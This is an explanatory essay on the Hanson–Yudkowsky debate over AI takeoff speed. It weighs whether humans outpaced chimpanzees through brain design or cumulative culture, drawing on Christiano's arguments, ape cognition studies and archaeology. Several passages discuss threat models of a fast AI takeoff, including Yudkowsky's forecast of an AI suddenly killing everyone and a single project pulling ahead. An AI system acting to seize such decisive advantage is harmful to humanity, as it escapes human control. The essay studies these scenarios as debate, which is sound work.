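In a spoof called "Is the City-ularity Near?", published on 9 February 2010, Hanson argued that minds, like cities, work well when a great many details are right. Land in and around New York City was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, which by his figures was more than a quarter of the value of all land in the developed countries. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, and nobody understands very well why it works. Hanson imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, build a better city, earn trillions from it, spend the money on a still better theory, and end up with a war machine that enslaves everyone else. He wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory.

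At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson asked the audience to imagine a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York, and predicted that few people would move there. Yudkowsky said that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular function, and that nobody looks for a mysterious "forwardness" spread through a car's parts. He also noted that the body has one large heart rather than a hundred small ones, and thought the brain likewise had a few major systems that work together.

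The city analogy is weaker than it looks. New York would keep its lead over a better-planned city in the desert mainly because its people are already there, and the new city would work only if everyone moved at once. An AI's builders don't have this problem, since they can load an entire library into a new design on the first day. But Hanson still had to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who are like two cities with nearly the same street plan, one of them enormously richer. If the plan matters little, the difference must come from what people have built up there over the years.

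### The explicit claim of 2011

Yudkowsky asked Hanson at Jane Street what he thought had happened between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson said that "something additional" had happened. Humans had developed the ability to transmit culture, which he called "the obvious explanation for why we've been able to grow faster". With language, people could accumulate insights socially instead of waiting for their genes to change.

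Hanson also imagined giving some humans better brain architecture and putting them in a forest cut off from everyone else. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them anyway, because it would have everything people had built up since they acquired language, probably about a million years ago. Most readers will agree that this would hold for the first few generations, but what happens later depends on how much faster the improved humans could learn, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky also expected an AI to copy what it wanted from the internet. The experiment leaves out that kind of access to existing knowledge, which would make the improved humans much more dangerous.

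On 3 July, four days after the debate, Hanson set out the cultural explanation in "Debating Yudkowsky". He wrote that chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry around, and humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, then large ones. He concluded that humans could have conquered the planet without any big architectural advantage.

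Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that a modest biological change had enormous consequences and that there was a threshold, but he placed the threshold in the accumulation of culture, while Yudkowsky had placed it in the nature of thinking. In "Foom Debate, Again", on 18 February 2013, Hanson extended the idea, writing that the jumps to humans, farming and industry all seemed mainly due to better ways of sharing innovations.

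Yudkowsky had objected at Jane Street that Hanson's view could succeed only if there was no master trick for producing knowledge. He suggested that there were at least two, learning and science. Chemists and biologists need different skills, but they all use the experimental method, and once people had it they developed the special skills quickly. Hanson replied in July that science had needed no change in the brain. He thought people had probably tried something like it many times, in communities too small to keep it going. The example of science supports Hanson, because it shows that a huge increase in the rate of discovery can come from a change in what people know and how they organise themselves.

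Hanson also said that workers are useful largely because they have learned a particular job from other people. Yudkowsky answered that a trading firm first hires very clever people and then teaches them the job, and that it would do worse with staff whose IQs were thirty points lower. He is probably right about the firm. But by his own argument about organs that need many genes, all healthy humans share the same complex brain machinery, so differences in IQ can't show how much a new piece of machinery would help. Hanson pointed out that the general factor in IQ tests need not reflect a single ability and could arise, for example, because people who are clever in one way tend to have children with people who are clever in another.

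### Whether the capacity for culture is architecture

The obvious objection to Hanson is that chimpanzees lack human culture because they lack the brain for it. Yudkowsky had made this point as early as June 2008. He wrote that people treat the instruction to test ideas by experiment as a great contribution and forget how much the brain contributes, since the same instruction would be useless to a chimpanzee. In his dialogue between the Believer and the Skeptic, the Believer predicts that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will outweigh any benefit it could give in return. In 2011 he mentioned Kanzi, an ape who grew up among humans and learned a remarkable amount from them without becoming a scientist. If culture is available to chimpanzees and they can't acquire it, the capacity for culture must come from brain design.

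Hanson could grant that a change in the brain gave humans culture and still doubt that many more such changes remained to be found. He said the scenario of an AI in a basement needs a series of changes as powerful as that one, because the AI starts out knowing almost nothing and has to overtake a world of competitors who know a great deal. He asked whether Yudkowsky was imagining some "metaculture" that machines would accumulate and humans could not.

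Yudkowsky's reply was about speed. A laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, it would get through a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds, and through all the time since Socrates in less than a day. Hanson said that everybody else would have fast machines in their basements too. In July he excluded the advantages of silicon from the architectural insights he was asking for, because all competing teams would share them. This is a fair argument about which project would win, but it doesn't address the position of humans, who would be slow whichever project won.

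By Hanson's own definition, the capacity for culture looks like architecture, because everything people have learned from each other depends on it. Hanson came close to admitting this in July 2011, when he wrote that any gains in brain architecture must have been mainly gains in spreading innovations. The dispute is then about whether the new architecture made individuals better at solving problems, which would have helped even a single hominin who had it, or better at learning from one another, which would have helped little unless others in the group had it too.

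An AI that solves problems better helps the project that owns it, while a better way of sharing discoveries helps everyone who takes part. This difference is smaller for machines than for apes, because one project can run a million copies of its AI and let them share discoveries only with each other. Better sharing could then put a single project ahead.

### Culture that changed the genes

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has worked out the cultural explanation much more fully than Hanson did. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not very impressive without the knowledge they inherit. One example is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate a plant called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate large amounts without the right preparation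 and grew weaker, and Burke and Wills both died. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but didn't know how to prepare nardoo.

In Henrich's account, genes and culture drove each other. Once a group had useful skills, such as toolmaking, hunting and cooking, individuals who learned them well had more surviving children, so selection favoured bigger brains and better social learning. Better learners could sustain more skills, which gave the next generation still more to gain from learning.

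It is hard to explain how this could start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and what an animal can work out for itself in one lifetime rarely makes up for that. Learning from others helps only if the others know something worth learning, and they won't until they have the brains for it. Henrich thinks most species are stuck at this point. He suggests that human ancestors escaped by a lucky combination of circumstances after they began to live on the ground. Their hands were free, and they could find tools that others had dropped. Predators forced them into larger groups, where they saw more of what others were doing. In larger groups, some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting all the other males. Children then had more known relatives, who could teach and feed them, and mothers could raise slow-growing, big-brained offspring. Henrich calls this part of the story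 speculative.

His account helps Hanson because it makes the human advantage collective, explains the threshold without a breakthrough in brain design, and gives free hands an important role, as Hanson did in 2011. If the gain came from knowledge beginning to accumulate at all, an AI that accumulates it slightly faster than people do would not repeat the jump, because it would join an economy that is already accumulating knowledge.

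But Henrich's loop also helps Yudkowsky. His comparison with a nuclear reactor needed a process in ape evolution that fed back on itself, and the loop is one. It is also a biological process that produced larger brains and better learners. On this account, culture and brain design worked together, and neither made the difference alone. The loop does undermine the idea that selection for intelligence was equally strong throughout, since each new skill increased the reward for being able to learn it.

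### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a different reply on that change in selection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revived some of Hanson's old arguments, added new ones, and took over from Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting for that ability. Little in a chimpanzee's life depends on doing science or building up culture. Traits under selection change steadily, but other traits can change abruptly when selection starts to act on them.

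A farmer who has selected cows for milk for a century and then switches to beef will see meat production rise quickly, because the earlier breeding ignored easy improvements, not because of anything special about how muscle grows. Similarly, apes may have had plenty of unused potential for culture, which selection began to exploit only when their way of life rewarded it. AI developers, by contrast, have wanted useful machines from the beginning, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

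Christiano also argued that the human jump can't be strong evidence that intelligence is jumpy by nature if there was already a good chance of seeing such a jump for another reason. Suppose that someone who expects smooth AI progress gives a 50 per cent chance to the story about changing selection. The jump is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is jumpy as it is if intelligence is smooth, so a person who began with a 20 per cent belief in jumpiness should end up with no more than 33 per cent. If the story had only a 5 per cent chance, the same person could go as high as 83 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how plausible a late change in selection was, and Henrich's loop makes it fairly plausible.

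Richard Ngo looked for a way to test this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave Christiano's reasoning its usual name, the changing selection pressures argument (see the wiki entry of that title). Ngo asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. By "simple" he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, about a sixtieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If such changes exist, evolution left easy gains unused, as Christiano's argument requires.

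Ngo also proposed a version in which a breeder keeps choosing the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they build one. Christiano would expect much steadier progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to look about the same. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replied that such simple changes obviously exist, since otherwise humans could not have arisen, and doubted that the whole dispute depended on them. But human ancestors had sixty times as long as Ngo's limit allows, so the fact that humans arose doesn't settle his question. No one can run the monkey experiment, and it is hard to say how a breeder would recognise progress towards civilisation in animals nowhere near it.

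### The exchange of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's post passage by passage. They started from very different forecasts (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano expected the world economy to double within some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

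Yudkowsky accepted part of the argument about selection. He wrote that since nobody had bred apes for generality, the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he thought Christiano had missed the most surprising fact, which was that brains selected for chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power plants. A change in selection can explain why humans became good at making stone tools, but it can't directly explain why they were also good at nuclear physics, which no ancestor had ever needed.

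He concluded that evolution had come across a change that adds many abilities at once. The change must also be fairly small, because natural selection can't add very many genes in the time available. If such a change exists for apes, something similar may exist for AI, whatever the developers are selecting for.

This is Yudkowsky's best argument against Christiano, and Hanson's account is the best answer to it. Humans with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before they built a power plant, and they managed it only after accumulating mathematics, metallurgy, chemistry and an industrial economy. The brain did turn out to be general, but part of what looks like generality in one brain is the work of an enormous number of people over thousands of years. Yudkowsky's point still holds in a weaker form, because chimpanzees could not have taken part in that work at any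 stage.

Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect on the world. He argued that a system with nineteen of the twenty insights it needs doesn't have 95 per cent of the intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added only a little to existing techniques and yet broke the trend in Go. He asked which company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which chimpanzees had got a tenth of the way to the Moon. These examples show that smooth progress in technique can produce sudden success, but they were chosen because the success was sudden. There are many more ordinary industries in which the second-best product sells nearly as well as the best.

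Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's method rested on ignorance. He thought Christiano had pointed out that evolution differs from engineering and then gone back to assuming smooth progress, without working out what the human case implied for engineers. The complaint is partly fair, because weakening the evidence for a jump doesn't create evidence for a smooth curve. Christiano needed the record of other technologies for that. But Yudkowsky had no curve for engineers' progress either, only the conclusion that a small change with wide effects must be possible.

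Yudkowsky conceded that machine learning had produced generality by another route. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, had what he called a shallow kind of generality. Neither was as deeply intelligent as a chimpanzee, he wrote, but each covered a wider range of tasks than its depth would suggest. Their training method, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, can store far more shallow patterns in the network than evolution can store in genes. He allowed that such systems might improve more gradually, but still expected somebody to come across the deeper kind before the shallow kind had transformed the economy.

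Christiano and Yudkowsky made one forecast that has since been settled. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score within days of each other. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two.

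### Models that learn from human writing

Today's language models are in some ways the AI that Hanson described. They inherit human culture and knowledge almost wholesale by training on a large part of everything people have written, and most of them share one basic design. When Sebastian Raschka compared the leading open models in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), he found their structure very similar to that of GPT-2, which was then six years old. The human jump may also be a poor guide to such systems. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution started every brain from scratch, so progress had to leap once culture let each generation build on the last. It argues that AI training has no similar leap ahead because models build on human culture from the start. But Hanson was wrong about how AI would acquire this knowledge. Models learned it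 when general learning systems were trained on raw data, an approach that proved much more realistic than he thought. Nobody had to enter it fact by fact, as Lenat had planned.

This can also count in favour of architecture, since Cyc's builders had access to the same libraries and got far less out of them. A change in training method can also bring large gains without new human knowledge. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a finished language model and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70, although the network's design stayed the same. *Foom & Doom 1*, also from 2025, goes further. It proposes that intelligence has a simple core, not yet discovered, and treats all language models as a detour from it. The DeepSeek result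 doesn't show which of these readings is right, because the model had already read a great deal of mathematics before the new training began. A cleaner test would give the same training to a model that had read almost no mathematics.

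## What apes, children and old stone tools show

In his Jane Street debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders. He said that people use very few animal species and chose them for obedience rather than intelligence. He suspected that chimpanzees mainly lacked social skills, and wasn't sure that they were much worse than humans at thinking. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson replied that even laboratories have roles that don't need much intelligence.

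A tamer ape, or one raised like a human child, should close much of the gap with humans if Hanson was right, but stop well short if Yudkowsky was.

### Tameness and upbringing

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that kits from this line followed a person's pointing to hidden food about as well as puppies did, and better than kits from ordinary stock. Selection on temperament had improved a social skill within a few dozen generations. This supports Hanson's idea that an animal's attitude to people limits what it can learn from them. But dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years, and few animals are more willing to take orders. They can herd sheep and find explosives, but they don't pass on a growing stock of knowledge to their puppies, so docility doesn't seem to be what starts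 a culture growing.

Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, whom he called probably the world's smartest chimpanzee. Kanzi was a bonobo, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of humans. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* dates the split between them to about two million years ago, long after the human line had separated from theirs. It also describes bonobos as more cooperative and more tolerant around food, though they rarely use tools in the wild. If apes mainly lack social skills, a bonobo was a better candidate than a chimpanzee.

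Kanzi was born in 1980 at a research centre near Atlanta, where the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother, Matata, to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. Matata learned only a handful, but Kanzi played nearby during her lessons, and when the researchers separated the two, they found that he already knew many of the symbols. At eight he heard 660 spoken requests, most of them unfamiliar combinations of words, and carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. He eventually used a few hundred symbols, but seldom more than two or three in a row, and mostly to ask for things.

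The bonobo Kanzi also learned to make stone tools. The archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick showed him how to strike sharp flakes from a rock so that he could cut a cord and open a box of food. He worked out for himself that throwing the rock at a hard floor was easier. Even after years of practice, his tools were cruder than the 2.6-million-year-old ones from Gona in Ethiopia.

Apes not raised among people do worse. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* describes four chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary who had failed to invent stone flakes in six hours with the materials. The researchers then tried six ways of showing them how, and none of the four learned. Perhaps an ape has to grow up among people before it can learn from such demonstrations. A small 1993 comparison by Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger suggests the same. Apes raised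 by people copied new actions on objects about as well as two-year-old children, while apes raised by their own mothers copied far fewer.

Other projects of this kind had more modest results. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald. She did better than him on many practical tests but never spoke, and he began to copy her noises. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs. After reviewing the videotapes, Terrace concluded that Nim was largely repeating what his teachers had just signed, and that his longer strings added little meaning.

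Kanzi comes closer than any other case to holding culture fixed and changing the brain. Rich human company from infancy took him far beyond any wild ape, to about a toddler's level in understanding speech. He stopped there, while the girl he was tested against went on learning. So upbringing explains much of the difference among apes but very little of the difference between an ape and an adult human. Hanson could fairly object that Kanzi was one animal in a human household, and that nobody has tried letting a community of such apes teach their own young for a thousand years.

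Deaf children in Nicaragua provide the opposite case, human brains with very little culture to learn from. In the late 1970s, new schools brought together children who had no common sign language. They made one up, and younger children who joined later turned it into a language with a regular grammar. Kanzi, by contrast, learned only part of the finished language around him. The children did need each other, since deaf children who grow up alone among hearing relatives invent useful gestures but not a full language.

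### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a larger comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. About half the tasks dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using tools. The rest dealt with other individuals and involved copying a solution, understanding gestures or guessing what somebody was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

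| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to show a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should have been ahead on both halves of the tests. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills let children learn everything else. This is close to Hanson's position, since it puts the human advantage in acquiring culture. But the skills appear by the age of two and a half, before any schooling, and Herrmann and colleagues regard them as evolved, which makes them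 part of the brain's design and supports Yudkowsky's side.

The test also bears on Hanson's remark about willingness. The researchers measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people, objects and food. The apes were bolder than the children, and bold apes did no better on the social tasks than timid ones, so reluctance to deal with people doesn't explain the apes' low scores. The children did have advantages that might explain some of the gap. They had been talking for about a year, they had watched adults demonstrate things all their lives, and the adults testing them were of their own species.

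The equal scores on the physical tasks are less informative than they look. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's, and got largely the same results as with apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for a bird whose brain weighs about 15 grams. If ravens score as well as chimpanzees, the tests may well miss differences in general ability between chimpanzees and toddlers. The apes were also nearly grown (the chimpanzees averaged ten years old), while the children had most of their development ahead of them. An adult human would get nearly everything right, but these tests don't show whether that improvement would come from brain maturation or accumulated learning.

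Herrmann and colleagues raised another possibility, which would help Yudkowsky. Children beat the apes on several physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as what was rattling in a cup. Perhaps humans are better at reasoning about causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts. Later work has also narrowed part of the social gap. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in advance towards where a person wrongly believes an object is, as if they understood the mistake. By far the largest difference in the 2007 results is in copying a solution.

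### The box with three stages

Culture is cumulative when people don't just copy a solution but build on it, until they have something that none of them could have invented alone. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to reproduce this process with a puzzle box. Pushing a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The apes and monkeys worked for carrot, apple and grapes, and the children for stickers of increasing size.

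Each of four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the puzzle box for 30 hours. One animal reached the last stage and four others reached the second. In four more groups, the researchers first trained a female to solve the whole box, but her example made little difference. Capuchin monkeys did no better in 53 hours. Eight small groups of children aged three and four had two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached the last stage.

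The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child told another what to do and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee gave another any food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their offspring more often than their offspring took it from them. Children who received more instruction and more stickers got further, and none of the 11 who had no help reached the last stage. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made cumulative culture possible.

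In National Geographic's report *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been as generous with candy as they were with stickers. She thought cumulative culture might be extremely rare in other species rather than absent. Another difficulty is that teaching may be a result of cumulative culture as well as a cause, since children who grow up being taught have plenty of opportunity to learn how to teach. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses causation in both directions.

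The larger gap in the design was that no child had worked on the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each, and nine solved all three stages. Children in groups did better on average, mainly because more of them got started. Only eight of 35 children in groups solved no stage, compared with 19 of the 35 who worked alone. Fifteen children in groups solved the last stage, compared with nine who worked alone, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

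The children who worked alone matter more to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky than the groups do. A quarter of them solved in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees, tested in groups, solved in 30 hours. Because these children worked alone, their advantage didn't come from learning from each other during the experiment. It could come from brains that are better at solving problems, or from three or four years of living with buttons, dials, toys and adults who set tasks, and of learning to understand an experimenter who says that there are three kinds of sticker to win. Separating these explanations would require testing children who had grown up without human culture, which would be unethical.

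Children of this age are also not very good at accumulating improvements. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, children took turns building the tallest tower they could from sticks and modelling clay, each seeing what the previous ones had made. Later towers were no taller than earlier ones. The human ability to improve on others' work seems to develop late, and may depend on much prior learning.

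Children seem readier than chimpanzees to switch to a better method, though chimpanzees can evidently do it too. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) taught 167 children an inefficient way to open a box and then showed them a quicker one. Most switched, though they often went back to the old method later. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, few chimpanzees switched while their old technique still worked. Once the researchers made that technique much more laborious, most of the chimpanzees that had seen the alternative adopted it, and the majority could later combine parts of what they had learned.

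### What chimpanzees learn from chimpanzees

Some researchers hold that apes never copy know-how. In their view, one chimpanzee's activity may draw another's attention to a stone or a termite mound, but the second animal then reinvents the technique. If this were right, no ape culture could get beyond what a single ape can work out, and the human ability to copy methods would look like a new mental mechanism.

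van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put this to the test with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball inside. For three months both groups had the machine and about 75 balls, and no animal solved it. The machine stayed in place for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside. The researchers then trained one female from each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes and let her use the machine in front of the others. Over the next two months 14 other chimpanzees learned the trick.

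All 14 that learned had been close to a success at least nine times. From the order in which they learned, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that each success an animal witnessed raised its learning rate by at least 46 per cent of the rate for learning alone. After witnessing ten, it would learn at least five and a half times as fast as it would alone. Rachel solved the machine after nine observations and went on to do so 926 times, while Renate was within a metre and a half of a success 406 times and never learned.

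The evidence for social learning isn't conclusive. In the second phase the researchers moved the machine to the fence of the indoor quarters and handed out the peanuts themselves, and no third group got this arrangement without a trained demonstrator. They also couldn't tell whether the learners copied the method or only learned which objects mattered. Still, eleven months of failure followed by 14 successes is hard to explain without social learning.

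This weakens the idea that humans crossed a threshold by becoming able to learn from others what they could not invent. In the same week, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that some bumblebees had also done this, learning to open a two-step box by watching a trained bee, although untrained colonies never worked it out. An ability that bumblebees have can't explain the jump from chimpanzees to humans. The human difference must lie in how reliably people copy, how much they copy, and how often they improve the result, all of which are matters of degree.

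Wild chimpanzees use different techniques in different places, and a few of these techniques seem to have been built up in steps. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued this for cracking nuts, digging for underground termites and extracting honey. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* is sympathetic, but points out that researchers have inferred this history rather than observed it. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues used genetic data to investigate it. Female chimpanzees usually move to another group when they mature, and could take skills with them. Where one site had a complex set of tools and another had only a simpler version, genetic markers indicated that females had once moved between the two. Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, told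 the University of Zurich that chimpanzees have a cumulative culture, "albeit at an early stage of development".

Genetic evidence of migration doesn't show who taught whom, and neighbouring groups may resemble one another for other reasons, such as similar food. If the interpretation is correct, though, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees may already have had the beginnings of cumulative culture. Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that the human line then changed its social life, with more movement between groups, until people depended on what they learned from one another. This adds a mechanism to Hanson's explanation and requires no sudden improvement in the individual brain.

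Among orangutans, social learning and individual intelligence appear to have risen together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using animals that lived in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems by themselves. This fits Henrich's account of skills and brains driving each other, and suggests that better brains also help animals when they are alone. If the same thing happened in the human line, better brains and better culture would be hard to separate as explanations, even in principle.

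### How many people it takes to keep a skill

If culture explains most of the jump from chimpanzees to humans, the number of people who share it should matter, even when their brains are the same. Henrich argued this in 2004, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia at the end of the last ice age, and its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Tasmanians then had only about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland. Their ancestors had made bone points, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, around the time Tasmanians largely stopped eating fish.

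In Henrich's model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but luck and experiment spread the results by an amount β, so a copy occasionally turns out better. The best copy improves as more people try. In a population of *N*, average skill changes in each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*). People slowly lose the skill when this is negative and improve it when it is positive.

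The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 5, as it might be for a skill that is easy to copy, about 83 people are enough to keep the skill going. If α/β is 9, it takes about 4,550, so a group of 4,000 would gradually lose it. A group can cross this threshold by growing or joining up with its neighbours, which would be Hanson's explanation. It can also cross if its members become slightly better at copying. If α/β falls from 9 to 8, the break-even population drops to under 1,700, and the group of 4,000 starts to improve the skill instead of losing it. A modest change in the brain would then have the kind of effect that Yudkowsky described, but only in a creature that already lived in large groups.

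The model is more convincing than the Tasmanian evidence for it. Dwight Read and other anthropologists have argued that Tasmanians had the tools they needed for their environment. Seals, shellfish and wallabies may have been better food than fish, and once Tasmanians stopped fishing, they no longer needed fishing gear. Tasmania is also a single case, so we can't tell what would have happened to a larger population in the same place.

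In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the number of kinds of fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had five or six times as many kinds of tool with 250 times the population, roughly what one would expect if the number of kinds depends on the logarithm of population. Contact between islands also seemed to help. Yap, which traded a good deal with other islands, had 43 kinds of tool for fewer than 5,000 people, while the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000. Ten societies is a small sample, however, and among hunter-gatherers, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the risk of running out of food predicted the size of a tool kit better than population did.

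Experiments on group size avoid some of these problems. Maxime Derex and colleagues had people in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and reported in 2013 that larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. The participants all had ordinary human brains, so group size alone made the difference, though the experiment lasted a few dozen minutes rather than a few thousand years.

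The theory is also in dispute. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* shows that population size matters much less in such models if complexity means how tightly the parts of a technique depend on each other, rather than how many parts it has. Yudkowsky meant this kind of complexity when he wrote about machines with many interdependent parts. Population and contact probably affect how much a culture can hold, but we don't know by how much. The evidence comes almost entirely from *Homo sapiens*, so no one knows what a chimpanzee population of 275,000 in close contact would achieve.

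### Was there a Cro-Magnon revolution?

In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky cited the "sudden cultural revolution" that came with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, a few tens of thousands of years ago. If tools and art had appeared suddenly, at the same time as a new kind of brain, this would be good evidence for a threshold in brain design. Many archaeologists once held a view similar to Yudkowsky's. Richard Klein, the best known of them, proposed that a genetic change some 50,000 years ago had completed the evolution of the modern mind.

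European sites do change abruptly about 45,000 years ago, and carved figurines, bone flutes and painted caves appear within a few thousand years. But the people who made them came from elsewhere. When newcomers replace the existing inhabitants, the local record jumps even if the newcomers' own culture developed slowly. In their 2000 paper "The Revolution That Wasn't", Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this is what had happened, and that the parts of modern behaviour had appeared in Africa one at a time over more than 200,000 years.

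Later finds have mostly supported them. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people were collecting pigments and carrying obsidian, a volcanic glass that makes sharp blades, over long distances by about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved patterns on ochre more than 70,000 years ago, and others nearby were making tiny standardised blades around the same time. Some of these innovations vanished for thousands of years before returning. Populations that grew, shrank and lost touch with one another explain that pattern more easily than a brain that kept improving.

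Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied Henrich's model to the question in 2009. They estimated from genetic data that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was some 100,000 years ago, when similar behaviour was appearing there. Estimates of ancient population density are very uncertain, so this explanation is at best a plausible alternative to Klein's mutation.

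The family tree of living people is a more serious problem for the idea of a late change in the brain. Geneticists put the split between the ancestors of southern Africa's San hunter-gatherers and those of most other people at more than 200,000 years ago, although the two groups continued to exchange some genes. All living peoples have full language, music, art and complicated technology. If the change had happened only in the ancestors of the Cro-Magnons, the San would not have it. The essential design was therefore probably in place before the split, at least 150,000 years before people painted caves in France.

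Yudkowsky didn't need the late date for his threshold. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he had already described the human brain as "running untouched in the background" while people invented farming and science. The Cro-Magnons' achievements could also have come from knowledge building up in brains that had stopped changing. In that case his threshold would be earlier, and he would lose one piece of his evidence for it.

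A slower change in the brain remains possible. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that early *Homo sapiens* skulls from 300,000 years ago held brains as large as ours but longer and flatter, and that the round modern shape developed gradually, reaching today's range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. They noted that this timing roughly matches the spread of modern behaviour. Nobody knows whether or how the rounding affected thought, and it doesn't support a sudden jump.

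### Three million years of stone tools

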